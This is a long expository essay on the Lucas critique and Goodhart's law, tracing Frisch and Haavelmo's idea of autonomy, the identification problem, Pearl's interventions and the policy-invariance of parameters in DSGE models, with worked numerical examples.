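Lucas presented his paper in April 1973, before Goodhart made his remark, so he can't have taken the idea from Goodhart, even though Goodhart's paper was published in 1975 and his own in 1976. Goodhart could have heard about Lucas's paper, since he went to conferences in Konstanz that Karl Brunner helped to organise, and Brunner had asked Lucas to write it. But Goodhart doesn't mention drawing on it in either of his accounts. In the encyclopaedia entry he calls his law a "throwaway line" and says that, unlike the Lucas critique, it had no deeper analysis behind it. The two men probably worked independently, on a problem that economists had known about for decades.

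Goodhart believes his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, because people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control them. He also considers his law somewhat more general than the critique, because the authorities may change their behaviour too.

### Moving activity out of the measure

In Lucas's examples, people respond to a change in their own prospects and have no interest in what happens to an economist's equation.

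A bank that faces a limit on its deposits has an interest in the official figure. Suppose a country's yearly spending is normally twice its broad money, at £100 billion and £50 billion. The central bank wants spending to fall to £90 billion, so it orders banks to cut deposits to £45 billion. To keep their customers, the banks move £5 billion into a new type of account that works like a deposit but falls outside the official definition of money. Broad money drops to £45 billion, but spending stays at £100 billion. Nobody has changed their spending plans or forecasts, but the ratio of spending to broad money has risen from 2 to about 2.2 because the official figure no longer counts the £5 billion.

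The Bank of England took this risk in late 1973, when the government demanded slower money growth without higher interest rates. The Bank limited the growth of interest-bearing deposits, a scheme that a colleague of Goodhart's named the "corset". Goodhart thinks it worked rather well at first, since broad money growth soon slowed. But the corset directly limited deposits that count as broad money, so the slowdown is weak evidence that it restrained spending.

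Officials can also distort a measure. Goodhart points out that authorities who have set a target want to announce that they met it, so they may adjust their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. Lucas's two equations leave this out, because in them the government follows its rule and everyone reports the results honestly.

An economist could still write evasion in Lucas's notation by treating the limit as part of $\lambda$ and the banks' response as part of $\theta(\lambda)$. But predicting evasion requires different knowledge. Knowing how households forecast their incomes helps an economist predict how they will spend a temporary payment, whereas predicting evasion requires knowing what substitutes banks can find, and the banks may not have invented those substitutes yet.

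### Control that erases the correlation

A relation can also vanish from the data when households and firms behave as before. For years, inflation has seemed unrelated to the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. Some economists concluded that the Phillips curve had weakened or disappeared. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, showed that a central bank doing its job well would produce this pattern even if the curve still held.

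A simplified version of their model has the Phillips curve

$$\pi = 2 + 0.5\,x + s$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $x$ is the output gap in per cent, and $s$ is a temporary shock to firms' costs, which averages zero. People always expect 2% inflation, the central bank's target. If the bank does nothing and $x$ moves only with ups and downs in spending that have no connection to $s$, an economist who plots inflation against output will find the true slope of 0.5.

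Now suppose the bank can control spending and dislikes both missing its inflation target and pushing output away from normal. It chooses $x$ to minimise

$$(\pi-2)^2 + 0.25\,x^2$$

Cancelling a boom or slump in spending helps with both aims, so the bank always does it, and these no longer appear in the data. A cost shock forces it to compromise. If $s = 2$, inflation would be 4% with output at its normal level. To bring inflation back to 2%, the bank would have to push output 4% below normal. The best compromise is $x = -2$, which leaves inflation at 3%. A cost shock of $-2$ leads to $x = 2$ and inflation of 1%. The economist's points now lie on a line that slopes downwards.

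| What the central bank does | Slope in the data | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| Does not respond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes the best compromise, with perfect control of output | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aims for the same compromise, with random errors in output as variable as the cost shocks | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row the Phillips curve still holds, although inflation and output are uncorrelated. If an official concluded from this that the curve had gone and let output run 4% above normal, inflation would rise by 2 points. This is the reverse of Lucas's third example, in which the data contain a clear trade-off that the government cannot use. Here the central bank constantly uses a trade-off that does not appear in the data.

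The model shows that a flat curve in the data is poor evidence of a flat curve in the economy, but good policy may not explain all of the flattening. People's expectations may also have become steadier as central banks gained control of inflation, which would be a change of the kind Lucas described. Economists can look for the true slope by comparing cities within a country. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the whole United States and cannot offset a boom in one city, so local booms are still visible in local data. McLeay and Tenreyro compared American metropolitan areas and found a clear Phillips curve.

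### A measure that becomes a target

Most people outside economics know the law in a form that Goodhart didn't write. Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar, applied the idea more widely in 1996. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it a year later in an article about auditing British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, she was writing about examination performance.

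Goodhart's version concerns a relation between two variables, such as money and national income. In 1973 £M3 was still an accurate count of the deposits it covered, but it had stopped moving with incomes in the usual way. Strathern's version concerns the relation between a measure and what it is supposed to indicate, such as exam results and what students have learned. If a school drills its pupils on past papers, their marks rise more than their knowledge does. Strathern's version is a special case of Goodhart's. It is important because the people being assessed have an obvious reason to raise the number by whatever means is easiest.

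The popular version of Goodhart's law leaves out cases in which nobody has a target to hit. In Lucas's consumption example, the old equation fails even though households aren't trying to score well on anything. The popular version also leaves out mistakes about cause and effect. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of a government that restricts sales of wedding rings to slow population growth, because ring sales predict births a year or so later. Couples respond by marrying without rings or having children without marrying. Even a perfect forecast of these responses could not have made the plan work, because rings don't cause births.

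Using a single name makes such differences easy to miss. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures that people now attribute to the law into several types.

### Is Goodhart's law more pessimistic?

Steele considers Goodhart's law "somewhat more pessimistic" than the Lucas critique. Lucas argues that economists can avoid the problem by building their models on relations that policy does not change. Goodhart's sentence covers any statistical regularity, with no mention of more stable relations underlying it. Steele adds that Goodhart may have exaggerated for effect.

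Taken literally, the sentence is false. A blog post, *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), gives the counterexample of hand-washing, which was associated with lower rates of infectious disease before governments required it of people who prepare food. Soap removes germs just as well when people wash because the law requires it. A regularity like this survives control because it rests on a physical process that doesn't depend on people's reasons for acting.

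Goodhart has since worked out a case in which a stable layer exists. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting some outcome from people's characteristics, as lenders do with credit scores. People can then falsify those characteristics, at a cost the statistician knows. Suppose the formula is $10 + 2x$ and exaggerating $x$ by $a$ costs $2a^2$. The exaggeration adds $2a$ to a person's prediction, so everyone does best by choosing $a = 0.5$, which raises every prediction by 1. The statistician can work this out in advance and publish $9 + 2x$ instead, and the predictions are as good as they would be with honest data. If the same exaggeration costs less when $x$ is large, the statistician may have to reduce the slope instead of the constant.

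The correction doesn't stop people from exaggerating. Anyone who reports honestly under the new formula gets a prediction 1 point too low, so each person still incurs a cost of 0.5 to exaggerate, and nobody gains by it. But the predictions are correct for the reason Lucas gave. The statistician has found two things that publishing the formula does not change: the cost of falsifying and the relation between people's true characteristics and the outcome. Hennessy and Goodhart present their method as a way to put the structural answer to the Lucas critique into practice.

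Goodhart is more pessimistic than Lucas about whether economists can find such a layer for a whole economy. He accepts that people won't keep making the same mistake forever, but in the memoir he calls it "ridiculous" to assume that everyone knows the true model of the world, since nobody does. Lucas's method for calculating new behaviour depends on a similar assumption. Even in the scoring problem, the neat correction requires the statistician to know the costs of cheating. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ in ways that make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

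## What makes a relation survive a change of policy?

Long before Lucas, the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and his student Trygve Haavelmo asked why some economic relations hold up better than others when conditions change. They used the word autonomy for the degree to which a relation survives changes elsewhere in the system.

### Frisch's objection to Tinbergen

From 1930 Frisch described an economy as a set of structural equations, one for each mechanism, such as how buyers respond to a price. *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) describes a letter from that year in which he pointed out that if there are as many exact equations as variables, normally only one set of values satisfies them all. An economist watching this economy would see the same values again and again, and couldn't work out any of the equations from them. For example, if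 a demand curve and a supply curve never move, the economist sees only the price and quantity where they cross, and countless other pairs of curves cross at the same point.

Random disturbances spread the points out, but this may not be enough to recover the relations. In a 1934 book, Frisch considered three variables that obey two relations. Each relation is a plane in three-dimensional space, so the observations cluster along the line where the two planes meet. Infinitely many other planes contain the same line, so a plane fitted to the data will reflect little except random errors.

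In 1938 Frisch used this argument to criticize the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who had tested theories of the business cycle statistically for the League of Nations. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Frisch called a system autonomous if one of its equations can change while the others stay the same. He thought Tinbergen had found only "coflux" relations, which hold between variables as long as the whole system keeps working as before.

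### Haavelmo's car

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to illustrate why some relations survive changes that break others. A driver who records the car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road can get a relation accurate enough for driving at any chosen speed. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any part wears out or changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction still hold in a worn car, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what the other parts are doing.

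Haavelmo defined a relation's autonomy by how widely the relation holds. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all structures, or complete systems of relations, that might describe the economy in any situation one could realistically imagine, and let $\omega_A$ be the subset in which a particular relation $A$ holds. The larger $\omega_A$ is compared with $\Omega$, the more autonomous $A$ is. "Size" can also mean importance or credibility, so likely structures can count for more than far-fetched ones.

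Suppose the slope of the road, its surface, the car's load and the condition of its engine can each take two states, which gives 16 possible structures. The recorded speeds are right in one of them, while the laws of friction hold in all 16.

Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it combines several others. It depends on all of them, so it can't be more autonomous than the least autonomous of them.

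Haavelmo used these ideas to explain why economists often find that an equation fits the data well and later breaks down. Theory suggests that many factors matter, but the economist drops some of them because a simpler equation fits just as well. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it accounts for. If Phelps was right that expected inflation had hardly varied, its factual influence was small. Economists could then leave it out of the Phillips curve with almost no loss of fit, even if its potential influence was large.

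A relation can persist for decades without being autonomous, because the changes that could break it may not have occurred. Goodhart's equation for broad money fitted well only until the Bank of England dropped its lending limits.

### Prices and the bank rate

Haavelmo showed how a relation can mislead a policymaker, using a simplified version of a theory by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. If banks charge less interest than the "normal" rate, at which saving equals investment, they create extra money and prices rise. With invented numbers, inflation is

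$$\pi = -2(r - n)$$

where $r$ is the banks' interest rate and $n$ is the normal rate. Suppose that the banks protect themselves by raising $r$ at half a point a year for every point of inflation. Then inflation is always twice the yearly rise in $r$:

$$\pi = 2\,\frac{dr}{dt}$$

If the normal rate is 5% and the banks charge 4%, inflation is 2% and the banks are raising their rate by one point a year. The second equation fits the data perfectly, so an official might conclude that raising interest rates pushes prices up. But if the government orders the banks to charge 6%, prices fall by 2% a year. The second equation fails because it depended on the banks' own rule for setting rates, which the order abolished.

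The form of the two equations doesn't show which one to use. In another economy, the second might survive instead. Haavelmo concluded that an economist has to know or imagine which relation would hold if somebody acted on it, and he called the construction of autonomous systems "an art".

### Invariant to which changes?

Haavelmo also warned that autonomy is relative, because any system of relations may follow from a more basic one that survives more changes. Lucas's Phillips curve example has several such layers. The estimated equation holds only while the government keeps its rule. The version with expected inflation survives a change in average inflation, but not a change in how predictable inflation is. A model survives both changes if it has separate parameters for how strongly sellers respond to prices and how much local prices vary. But a warehouse subsidy might change the sellers'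 response by making goods easier to store.

In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, Rust points out that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters, although the structural approach to econometrics assumes that there are.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave a weaker definition in 1962. Heckman (2010) summarises it in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. A relation is structural if it is invariant to a class of policy interventions, and economists can use it to forecast the effects of policies in that class. On this definition, calling a parameter structural means little without specifying which policies it is supposed to survive. An economist advising on interest rates needs parameters that survive changes in interest rates, but they don't also have to survive a subsidy for warehouses.

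### Marschak and the monopolist

Jacob Marschak worked with Haavelmo's ideas at the Cowles Commission, a research institute. He argued in 1953 that the knowledge an economist needs depends on the decision to be made. Heckman explains why in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999). If a government has used a policy before, an economist can look up what happened and adjust for other changes since. If the policy is new, the economist needs to know the separate mechanisms and how the policy resembles something that has varied in the past. Marschak's main example was a tax on a previously untaxed good. Buyers respond to the price with the tax and sellers to the price without it. Both have responded to price changes before, so an economist can use demand and supply curves estimated from earlier years to predict the effect of the tax.

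The case of a monopolist shows how the required knowledge differs between two policies. A firm with no competitors can sell $q$ units at a price of $p = 100 - q$. Each unit costs 20 to make, and the government takes a tax of $t$ on each. The firm's profit is

$$(100 - q - 20 - t)\,q$$

which is highest when $q = (80 - t)/2$.

Suppose the government has already tried taxes of 0, 10 and 20, and the firm produced 40, 35 and 30 units. An economist who knows nothing about demand or costs can fit the line $q = 40 - 0.5t$ to these figures. The line correctly predicts output of 32.5 units at a tax of 15. It also correctly predicts 25 units at a tax of 30, though the economist must then assume that the line stays straight beyond the taxes already tried.

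Now the government abolishes the tax and forbids any price above 50. The line is no help, because many combinations of demand and cost lead to exactly the same line but different responses to the ceiling:

| Demand | Unit cost | Output with tax $t$ | Output with a price ceiling of 50 and no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 100 - q$ | 20 | $(80-t)/2$ | 50 |
| $p = 120 - q$ | 40 | $(80-t)/2$ | 70 |
| $p = 140 - q$ | 60 | $(80-t)/2$ | 0 |

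Without a tax or a ceiling, each of these firms would produce 40 units. The ceiling makes the first two produce more, because they can no longer gain by holding back output to raise the price. The third firm shuts down because it would lose 10 on every unit.

To tell them apart, the economist needs records of prices as well as output. At taxes of 0, 10 and 20, the first firm charges 60, 65 and 70. Its price rises by 1 for each unit that sales fall, so the economist can trace the demand curve. This works because the tax changes how much the firm wants to sell without changing what buyers are willing to pay. If the firm maximises profit, its unit cost must then be 20. The economist still has to extend the demand curve down to a price of 50, although the firm has never charged less than 60.

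By Hurwicz's definition, $q = 40 - 0.5t$ is structural for changes in the tax, even though it is a reduced-form relation, but not for price ceilings. The demand curve is structural for both. Heckman draws from Marschak's argument the practical rule that economists should answer a well-defined question with as few assumptions as possible, and he calls it Marschak's Maxim. Often they need only a combination of the structural parameters, such as the gap between 100 and 20 in this example, and can estimate it much more easily than each parameter separately.

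The maxim doesn't remove Lucas's problem. If the monopolist can store its product, its output this year depends on the tax it expects next year, so the line relating its output to the tax holds only while the government sets taxes in the usual way. Marschak knew that a policy could change the structure, but Goutsmedt and colleagues report that he thought few policies would. Hoover (2012) writes in *On the Reception of Haavelmo’s Econometric Thought* that economists largely neglected autonomy after Marschak until Lucas raised it again, crediting Marschak but not Haavelmo.

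### Replacing one equation

Haavelmo described a structural change as replacing one equation in a system while the rest stay the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a general theory of causation around this operation. In his structural causal models, each variable has an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value or a new rule. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ when somebody sets $x$, to distinguish it from $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ when somebody observes $x$.

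Pearl credits the economists Wold and Strotz with the idea of deleting an equation. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (1960), they asked when a parameter in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal meaning. They answered by treating such a system as an approximation to an underlying chain of causes, or as a description of the equilibrium that chain reaches.

In the monopolist's case, one equation describes the firm's choice of output and another describes the price buyers will pay. The price ceiling replaces the firm's rule with "sell whatever buyers will take at 50" and leaves the buyers' equation unchanged. In Haavelmo's banking example, the government's order replaces the banks' rule and leaves the response of inflation unchanged.

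We can use the same equations to answer counterfactual questions about a particular year. Suppose the monopolist chose to produce 40 units before knowing exactly how strong demand would be, and sold them at 63 instead of the usual 60. An economist can infer that buyers were willing to pay 3 more than usual that year. If the firm had produced 50 units and demand had been just as strong, the price would have been 53.

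These calculations assume that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. The large econometric models that Lucas criticised did not meet this condition. Heckman describes this failure as a problem of missing variables. The models left out expectations, so their parameters appeared to drift whenever policy, or anything else that affects expectations, began to behave differently. Pearl's method can be used to calculate the effect of an intervention once someone has specified the mechanisms, but specifying them correctly still requires the knowledge that Haavelmo described.

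The philosopher James Woodward made invariance part of the meaning of causation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Roughly, he counts a relation as causal if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the cause, even if it fails under others. The intervention must change the cause without affecting the outcome by any other route. By this standard the relation between the gas pedal and the speed of Haavelmo's car is causal, despite its low autonomy, because pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but the relation is not causal, because nobody can bring on a storm by moving the needle.

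In Lucas's Phillips curve example, inflation is a cause of output because a surprise rise in inflation meets Woodward's condition and raises output. An announced rise doesn't meet the condition, because it also affects output through expectations. An economist can therefore be right that one variable causes another and still be wrong about the effect of a policy that changes the first.

### Why observation cannot settle the structure

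Suppose that money growth and spending growth move closely together, and an economist wants to know whether the central bank can raise spending by creating money. Let $m$ and $s$ be the two growth rates, measured in percentage points from their averages. If money drives spending, the structure might be

$$m = u, \qquad s = 0.8\,m + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent, normally distributed disturbances with variances of 1 and 0.36. But perhaps firms borrow more when spending rises, and banks create money by lending to them. The structure would then be

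$$s = u, \qquad m = 0.8\,s + v$$

In both cases, $m$ and $s$ have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The same figures can also arise if business confidence drives both and neither affects the other.

| Structure | Average $s$ when $m = 2$ is observed | Average $s$ when the central bank sets $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Money drives spending | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Spending drives money | 1.6 | 0 |
| Confidence drives both | 1.6 | 0 |

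The three structures imply the same probability for every possible set of observations of $m$ and $s$, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. Koopmans (1949) divided the economist's task into two steps: inferring the joint probability distribution from the observations, then inferring the structural equations from that distribution. More data of the same kind helps only with the first step. The second, which he called the identification problem, requires assumptions from outside the data. Heckman adds that when those assumptions are just enough to pick out one structure, the data cannot test them.

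The order in which two variables move doesn't reliably show which causes the other, because people act on what they expect. When firms delay buying machines because they expect a tax credit, investment falls before the credit takes effect. Heckman makes the same point about a standard statistical test of whether past values of one variable help predict another. If firms invest because they correctly foresee future prices, the test will indicate that investment causes prices.

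An experiment can show which of two variables causes the other, and so can an outside influence that directly affects only one of them, as the tax affected only the monopolist. Statisticians can also often identify the cause if the relations are linear, the disturbances are independent but not normally distributed, and no hidden third variable affects both.

A change of regime can also provide evidence about which variable is the cause. Suppose that money drives spending and that the central bank becomes more erratic, so the variance of $m$ rises from 1 to 4. An economist who predicts spending from money will find the same slope as before, 0.8. One who predicts money from spending will find that the slope has risen from 0.8 to about 1.1. The first economist can explain the data with a single change, in the central bank's behaviour, while the second, to maintain that spending drives money,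 would have to suppose that several parameters happened to change together. But this reasoning relies on the other mechanisms staying the same when policy changes. If households and firms respond to the erratic policy by changing how they spend, the slope of 0.8 will change too, and the economist may no longer be able to tell which variable is the cause.

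## Did economists find parameters that policy does not move?

After Lucas's critique, economists needed the function $\theta(\lambda)$, which describes how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule. In the late 1970s Lucas and Sargent proposed to derive it by estimating people's tastes and the technology they work with. Policy changes people's decisions, but it may not change their tastes or technology. An economist who knows the tastes and technology can calculate people's best decisions under any rule, including one that no government has tried.

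*Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, a 1982 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, became the template for this kind of work. In their model, households decide how much to work and save, and random changes in productivity cause booms and recessions. The models that grew out of it are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In them, the whole economy's behaviour follows from households and firms that plan ahead, face random shocks and trade in markets that must all balance. Later versions added a central bank and prices that adjust slowly.

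As DSGE models multiplied, economists kept the original motivation of separating lasting features of the economy from policy and from passing fluctuations, according to *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022). Central banks found this attractive. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) lists the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain among the institutions estimating DSGE models by 2007.

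### A tax cut, step by step

A small model from Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, shows how the method works. One household stands for the whole population. It likes consumption $C$ and dislikes working hours $H$, and its satisfaction in each quarter is

$$\ln C - \frac{(H/B)^{1+1/\nu}}{1+1/\nu}$$

The parameter $B$ sets how much the household works in general. The parameter $\nu$, the elasticity of labour supply, is the percentage by which hours rise when take-home pay rises by 1% and consumption stays the same. Both are supposed to describe tastes.

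The government taxes wages at 29% and wants to know the long-run effect of a cut to 22%. The tax has never changed, so past data contain no direct evidence.

The household works up to the point where another hour costs it as much in effort as the extra pay is worth. If $W$ is the wage and $\tau$ the tax rate, this means

$$\frac{H^{1/\nu}}{B^{1+1/\nu}} = \frac{(1-\tau)W}{C}$$

Firms in this model pay out 64% of output $Y$ as wages, so $WH = 0.64\,Y$. Multiplying both sides by $H$ and rearranging gives

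$$H = B\left[\frac{0.64\,(1-\tau)}{C/Y}\right]^{\nu/(1+\nu)}$$

An economist estimates $\nu$ from data collected under the old tax, gets 1.72, and then solves the model again with the new tax. Revenue falls. The government in this model still returns 36% of revenue to households and spends the rest, so its purchases drop from 14.3% of output to 11.5%. Investment stays at 25.1% of output, so consumption rises from 60.6% to 63.5%.

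The term in brackets goes from 0.750 to 0.787, an increase of 4.9%. Raising 1.049 to the power 1.72/2.72 gives 1.031, so hours rise by 3.1%. Output also rises by 3.1%, because firms add machines in proportion to hours. Consumption rises by 7.9%.

The economist has changed the tax rate, recalculated everything that depends on it, and held $B$ and $\nu$ fixed. The answer is right only if the tax cut does not change $B$ or $\nu$.

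### One household standing for many

Chang and colleagues tested this on a simulated economy, where they could know the true answer. Its households differ in wealth and productivity roughly as American households do. They can't borrow much or insure themselves against a fall in earnings, and each either works a fixed number of hours or doesn't work. The researchers generated 200 quarters of data under the old taxes, fitted the one-household model to the totals, and used it to predict the effects of several reforms. Then they ran the reforms in the simulated economy.

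The table gives long-run percentage changes. Each prediction is the middle of the model's 90% range. Welfare is the change in consumption that would, on average, help or hurt households as much as the reform, ignoring the transition. The "1960 policy" combines that year's lower wage tax, higher capital tax and smaller transfers.

| Reform | Hours, predicted | Hours, actual | Welfare, predicted | Welfare, actual |
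|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax cut from 29% to 22% | 3.1 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Capital tax raised from 35% to 47% | −0.3 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| Transfers raised from 36% to 50% of revenue | −3.1 | −5.5 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 1960 policy | 5.3 | 9.4 | 0.3 | −3.1 |

The model predicted only half the effect of the tax cut on hours worked. It also ranked the tax cut as the best reform for welfare, although the larger transfers were better. It predicted a small gain from the 1960 policy, which was actually the worst.

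The supposedly fixed parameters changed with policy. When Chang and colleagues refitted the model to long simulations of each regime, $\nu$ was 2.14 under the old policy, 1.44 after the wage tax cut and 3.58 with larger transfers, even though no household's tastes had changed. If people either work or don't, the response of total hours depends on how many of them are nearly indifferent between working and not working, and a tax cut brings many of those people into work. They are less productive than average, so average productivity falls, which appears in the fitted model as worse technology.

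The old data gave no warning. The one-household model fitted them so well that a standard statistical comparison preferred it to a much more flexible set of equations by odds of about ten billion to one. (On actual American data, the odds went heavily the other way.)

The researchers could make $\nu$ much more stable by adjusting labour for each worker's productivity, but statisticians can't observe productivity well enough to do this for a real country. When they let households choose any number of hours, $\nu$ stayed at about 0.37 in every regime they tried. So adding up different people doesn't always make the parameters change with policy, but it did here because the reforms changed who was working.

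### How often do firms change their prices?

Central banks rely heavily on a parameter that was never very close to tastes or technology. In 1983 the economist Guillermo Calvo proposed a simple model of slow-moving prices in which every firm has the same fixed probability of being allowed to choose a new price each period. The parameter, $\theta_p$, is the probability that a firm has to wait, so the average time between choices is $1/(1-\theta_p)$ periods. With quarterly periods and $\theta_p = 0.75$, that is a year.

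The assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, because the economist doesn't have to track which firms most need a new price. But it is odd to hold fixed while evaluating monetary policy. A firm that leaves its price alone for a year falls 2% behind if inflation is 2% and 10% behind if inflation is 10%, so it has a good reason to change its price sooner when inflation is higher.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez looked for such changes in American data from 1955 to 2000. With every parameter fixed, they estimated $\theta_p$ at 0.91, which implies that firms wait about 11 quarters on average between price choices. They then let selected parameters drift over time in a model whose firms and households know about the drift and plan for it. In one exercise, the Federal Reserve's estimated response to inflation became much stronger around 1980. In another, the estimated average wait was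 long in the late 1950s, fell during the 1960s as inflation rose, and lengthened again from the late 1970s. They concluded that models with a fixed $\theta_p$ leave out how firms decide when to reprice.

They also urged caution because they had only 184 quarters of data and their model left out shocks, such as changes in energy prices, whose effects might have shown up as drift in the parameter.

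Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, raised a more serious problem, which is that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez held the Federal Reserve's rule constant whenever they let the pricing parameters drift. If the Federal Reserve's behaviour changed and this altered how long bursts of inflation lasted, a model that rules out a change in policy could fit the new pattern only by moving the pricing parameters, even if firms behaved as before. Cogley accepted that letting everything drift together was beyond the computing methods of the time.

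In earlier work with Argia Sbordone, Cogley had let the trend in inflation drift and kept the pricing parameters constant. They estimated the probability of waiting at 0.60, so half of all prices change within about 4.1 months. Records of individual American prices gave a similar figure of 4.4 months. The model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a statistical model without its restrictions, and letting the pricing parameters vary did not clearly improve the fit. In another comment on the paper, Schorfheide fitted a model with constant parameters separately to three post-war periods. Some parameters differed between periods, but the trade-off between inflation and output changed little.

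Cogley considered the question open, and the evidence on both sides supports that view for the inflation rates Americans experienced in those decades. It would be very surprising if $\theta_p$ stayed the same in a country where prices double every month. As with autonomy in general, the parameter can be stable enough to use for some policy changes but not others.

### Good advice from a wrong model

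Cogley also explained why some drift in estimated parameters is almost inevitable when policy changes. If a model is exactly right, long samples from two different policy rules will give the same estimates of tastes and technology. If the model leaves something out, the estimates will partly compensate for the omission, and the values that compensate best under one rule are usually not the best under another. Every usable model leaves something out, so he thought economists could at most hope that the parameters wouldn't move much.

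Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, tested how much it matters for a central bank if its model's parameters change with policy. As Chang and colleagues describe an earlier version, they simulated an economy under two monetary policies, with firms that choose when to change their prices and pay a cost each time. They then gave the central bank a model that instead used Calvo's assumption that firms have a fixed probability of changing their prices. Some of the model's estimates of tastes and technology changed with the policy, but the policies it recommended still worked well in the simulated economy.

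The earlier example of a central bank with a hidden Phillips curve suggests one reason this can happen. After a cost shock of 2, the bank's best choice was to push output 2% below normal, which cuts its loss, the quantity it tries to minimise, from 4 to 2. Suppose the bank wrongly believes the slope of the Phillips curve is 0.25, half its true value. It will push output 1.6% below normal, and its loss will be 2.08. The loss changes slowly near the best policy, so a bad estimate raises the loss very little.

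A finance ministry choosing between a tax cut and larger transfers does not have that protection. The two reforms work through different mechanisms, and leaving one out of the model can reverse their ranking, as it did in simulations by Chang and colleagues. The success of Cogley and Yagihashi's central bank is also a single example, with one kind of error in its model.

### Restrictions that nobody believes

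In his 1980 paper *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Christopher Sims criticized the assumptions behind large economic models. He thought most of the assumptions that economists used to tell demand from supply were "incredible", and that accounting for people's expectations made them even less credible. For example, frost in Brazil may raise American demand for coffee, because people who read about it stock up before the price rises. An economist who left Brazilian weather out of the demand equation because frost doesn't change anyone's taste for coffee would miss this effect.

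Sims proposed that economists start from vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables and impose few restrictions from theory. Lucas's argument applies to these equations too, because their coefficients describe behaviour under the policies of the sample period. Sims answered that true changes of regime are rare, and that most policy decisions are moves within a pattern people already know.

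DSGE models replaced the old restrictions with new ones, such as the exact formula for the household's satisfaction in the tax example. Economists can defend each of these with theory, which makes them easier to argue about but not necessarily more believable. The data don't always help. Two parameters, including the rate at which machines wear out, were hard to identify, so Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had to fix them before estimating the rest.

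### A change that nobody expected

Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon argued in 1984 that Lucas's method contradicts his own premise that people form expectations about policy. The method compares two policy rules and assumes that people expect each one to last forever, so they think a change is impossible until it happens. If governments do choose between rules, people should know this and allow for it.

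Lucas's Phillips curve example shows the difference this makes. Output rises by 0.8% for each point of unexpected inflation, and the government moves average inflation from 2% to 6%. Lucas's method predicts that average output won't change. But suppose people always think there is a one-in-four chance that the government will switch to the other rule within a year. Under the old rule, they expect average inflation of 3% and get 2%, so output averages 0.8% below normal. Under the new rule, they expect 5% and get 6%, so output averages 0.8% above normal. The switch raises average output by 1.6% for as long as people keep expecting a reversal.

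Economists can answer this by putting the chance of a switch into the model. Lucas did so in his investment tax credit example, where firms know how often the credit comes and goes. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez did it for gradual changes in the Federal Reserve's rule. But a government could also change how often it switches, and then the same objection applies. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez said they doubted that the parameters describing the drift in the rule were structural either, but they set the doubt aside to avoid an infinite regress. The objection is much weaker for a rare reform that people thought unlikely, since treating it as a surprise is close to the truth.

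### How do people actually forecast?

Many Keynesian modellers accepted that expectations matter but rejected rational expectations as the way to model them. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that Lawrence Klein, who had built one of the models Lucas criticised, wanted economists to study how people form expectations and base their models on the results.

Survey findings about how people form expectations can also depend on policy. If inflation has been close to 2% for twenty years, surveys may find that households expect 2% whatever happened last month. An economist who builds this into a model as a fixed habit will be wrong once inflation reaches 8% and people start watching prices. Economists need surveys from several policy regimes, or a theory of how people learn, to find out how people's forecasting changes.

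*The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) returns to the problem for models in which households differ. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage needs to forecast interest rates. In these models, interest rates depend on how much everybody else owns and earns, so a household with rational expectations has to forecast the entire distribution of wealth and income. Even if the distribution is summarised by ten numbers, each with ten possible values, the household has ten billion situations to plan for. Economists with powerful computers struggle to solve this, and Moll finds it implausible that ordinary households can.

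Chang and colleagues' results are a reason to model many different households, since the parameters of a model with one household can move with policy. But including many households makes the usual assumption about expectations much less believable. To keep their own simulation manageable, Chang and colleagues assumed that households forecast using only the total amount of capital, a shortcut that Moll also considers unrealistic.

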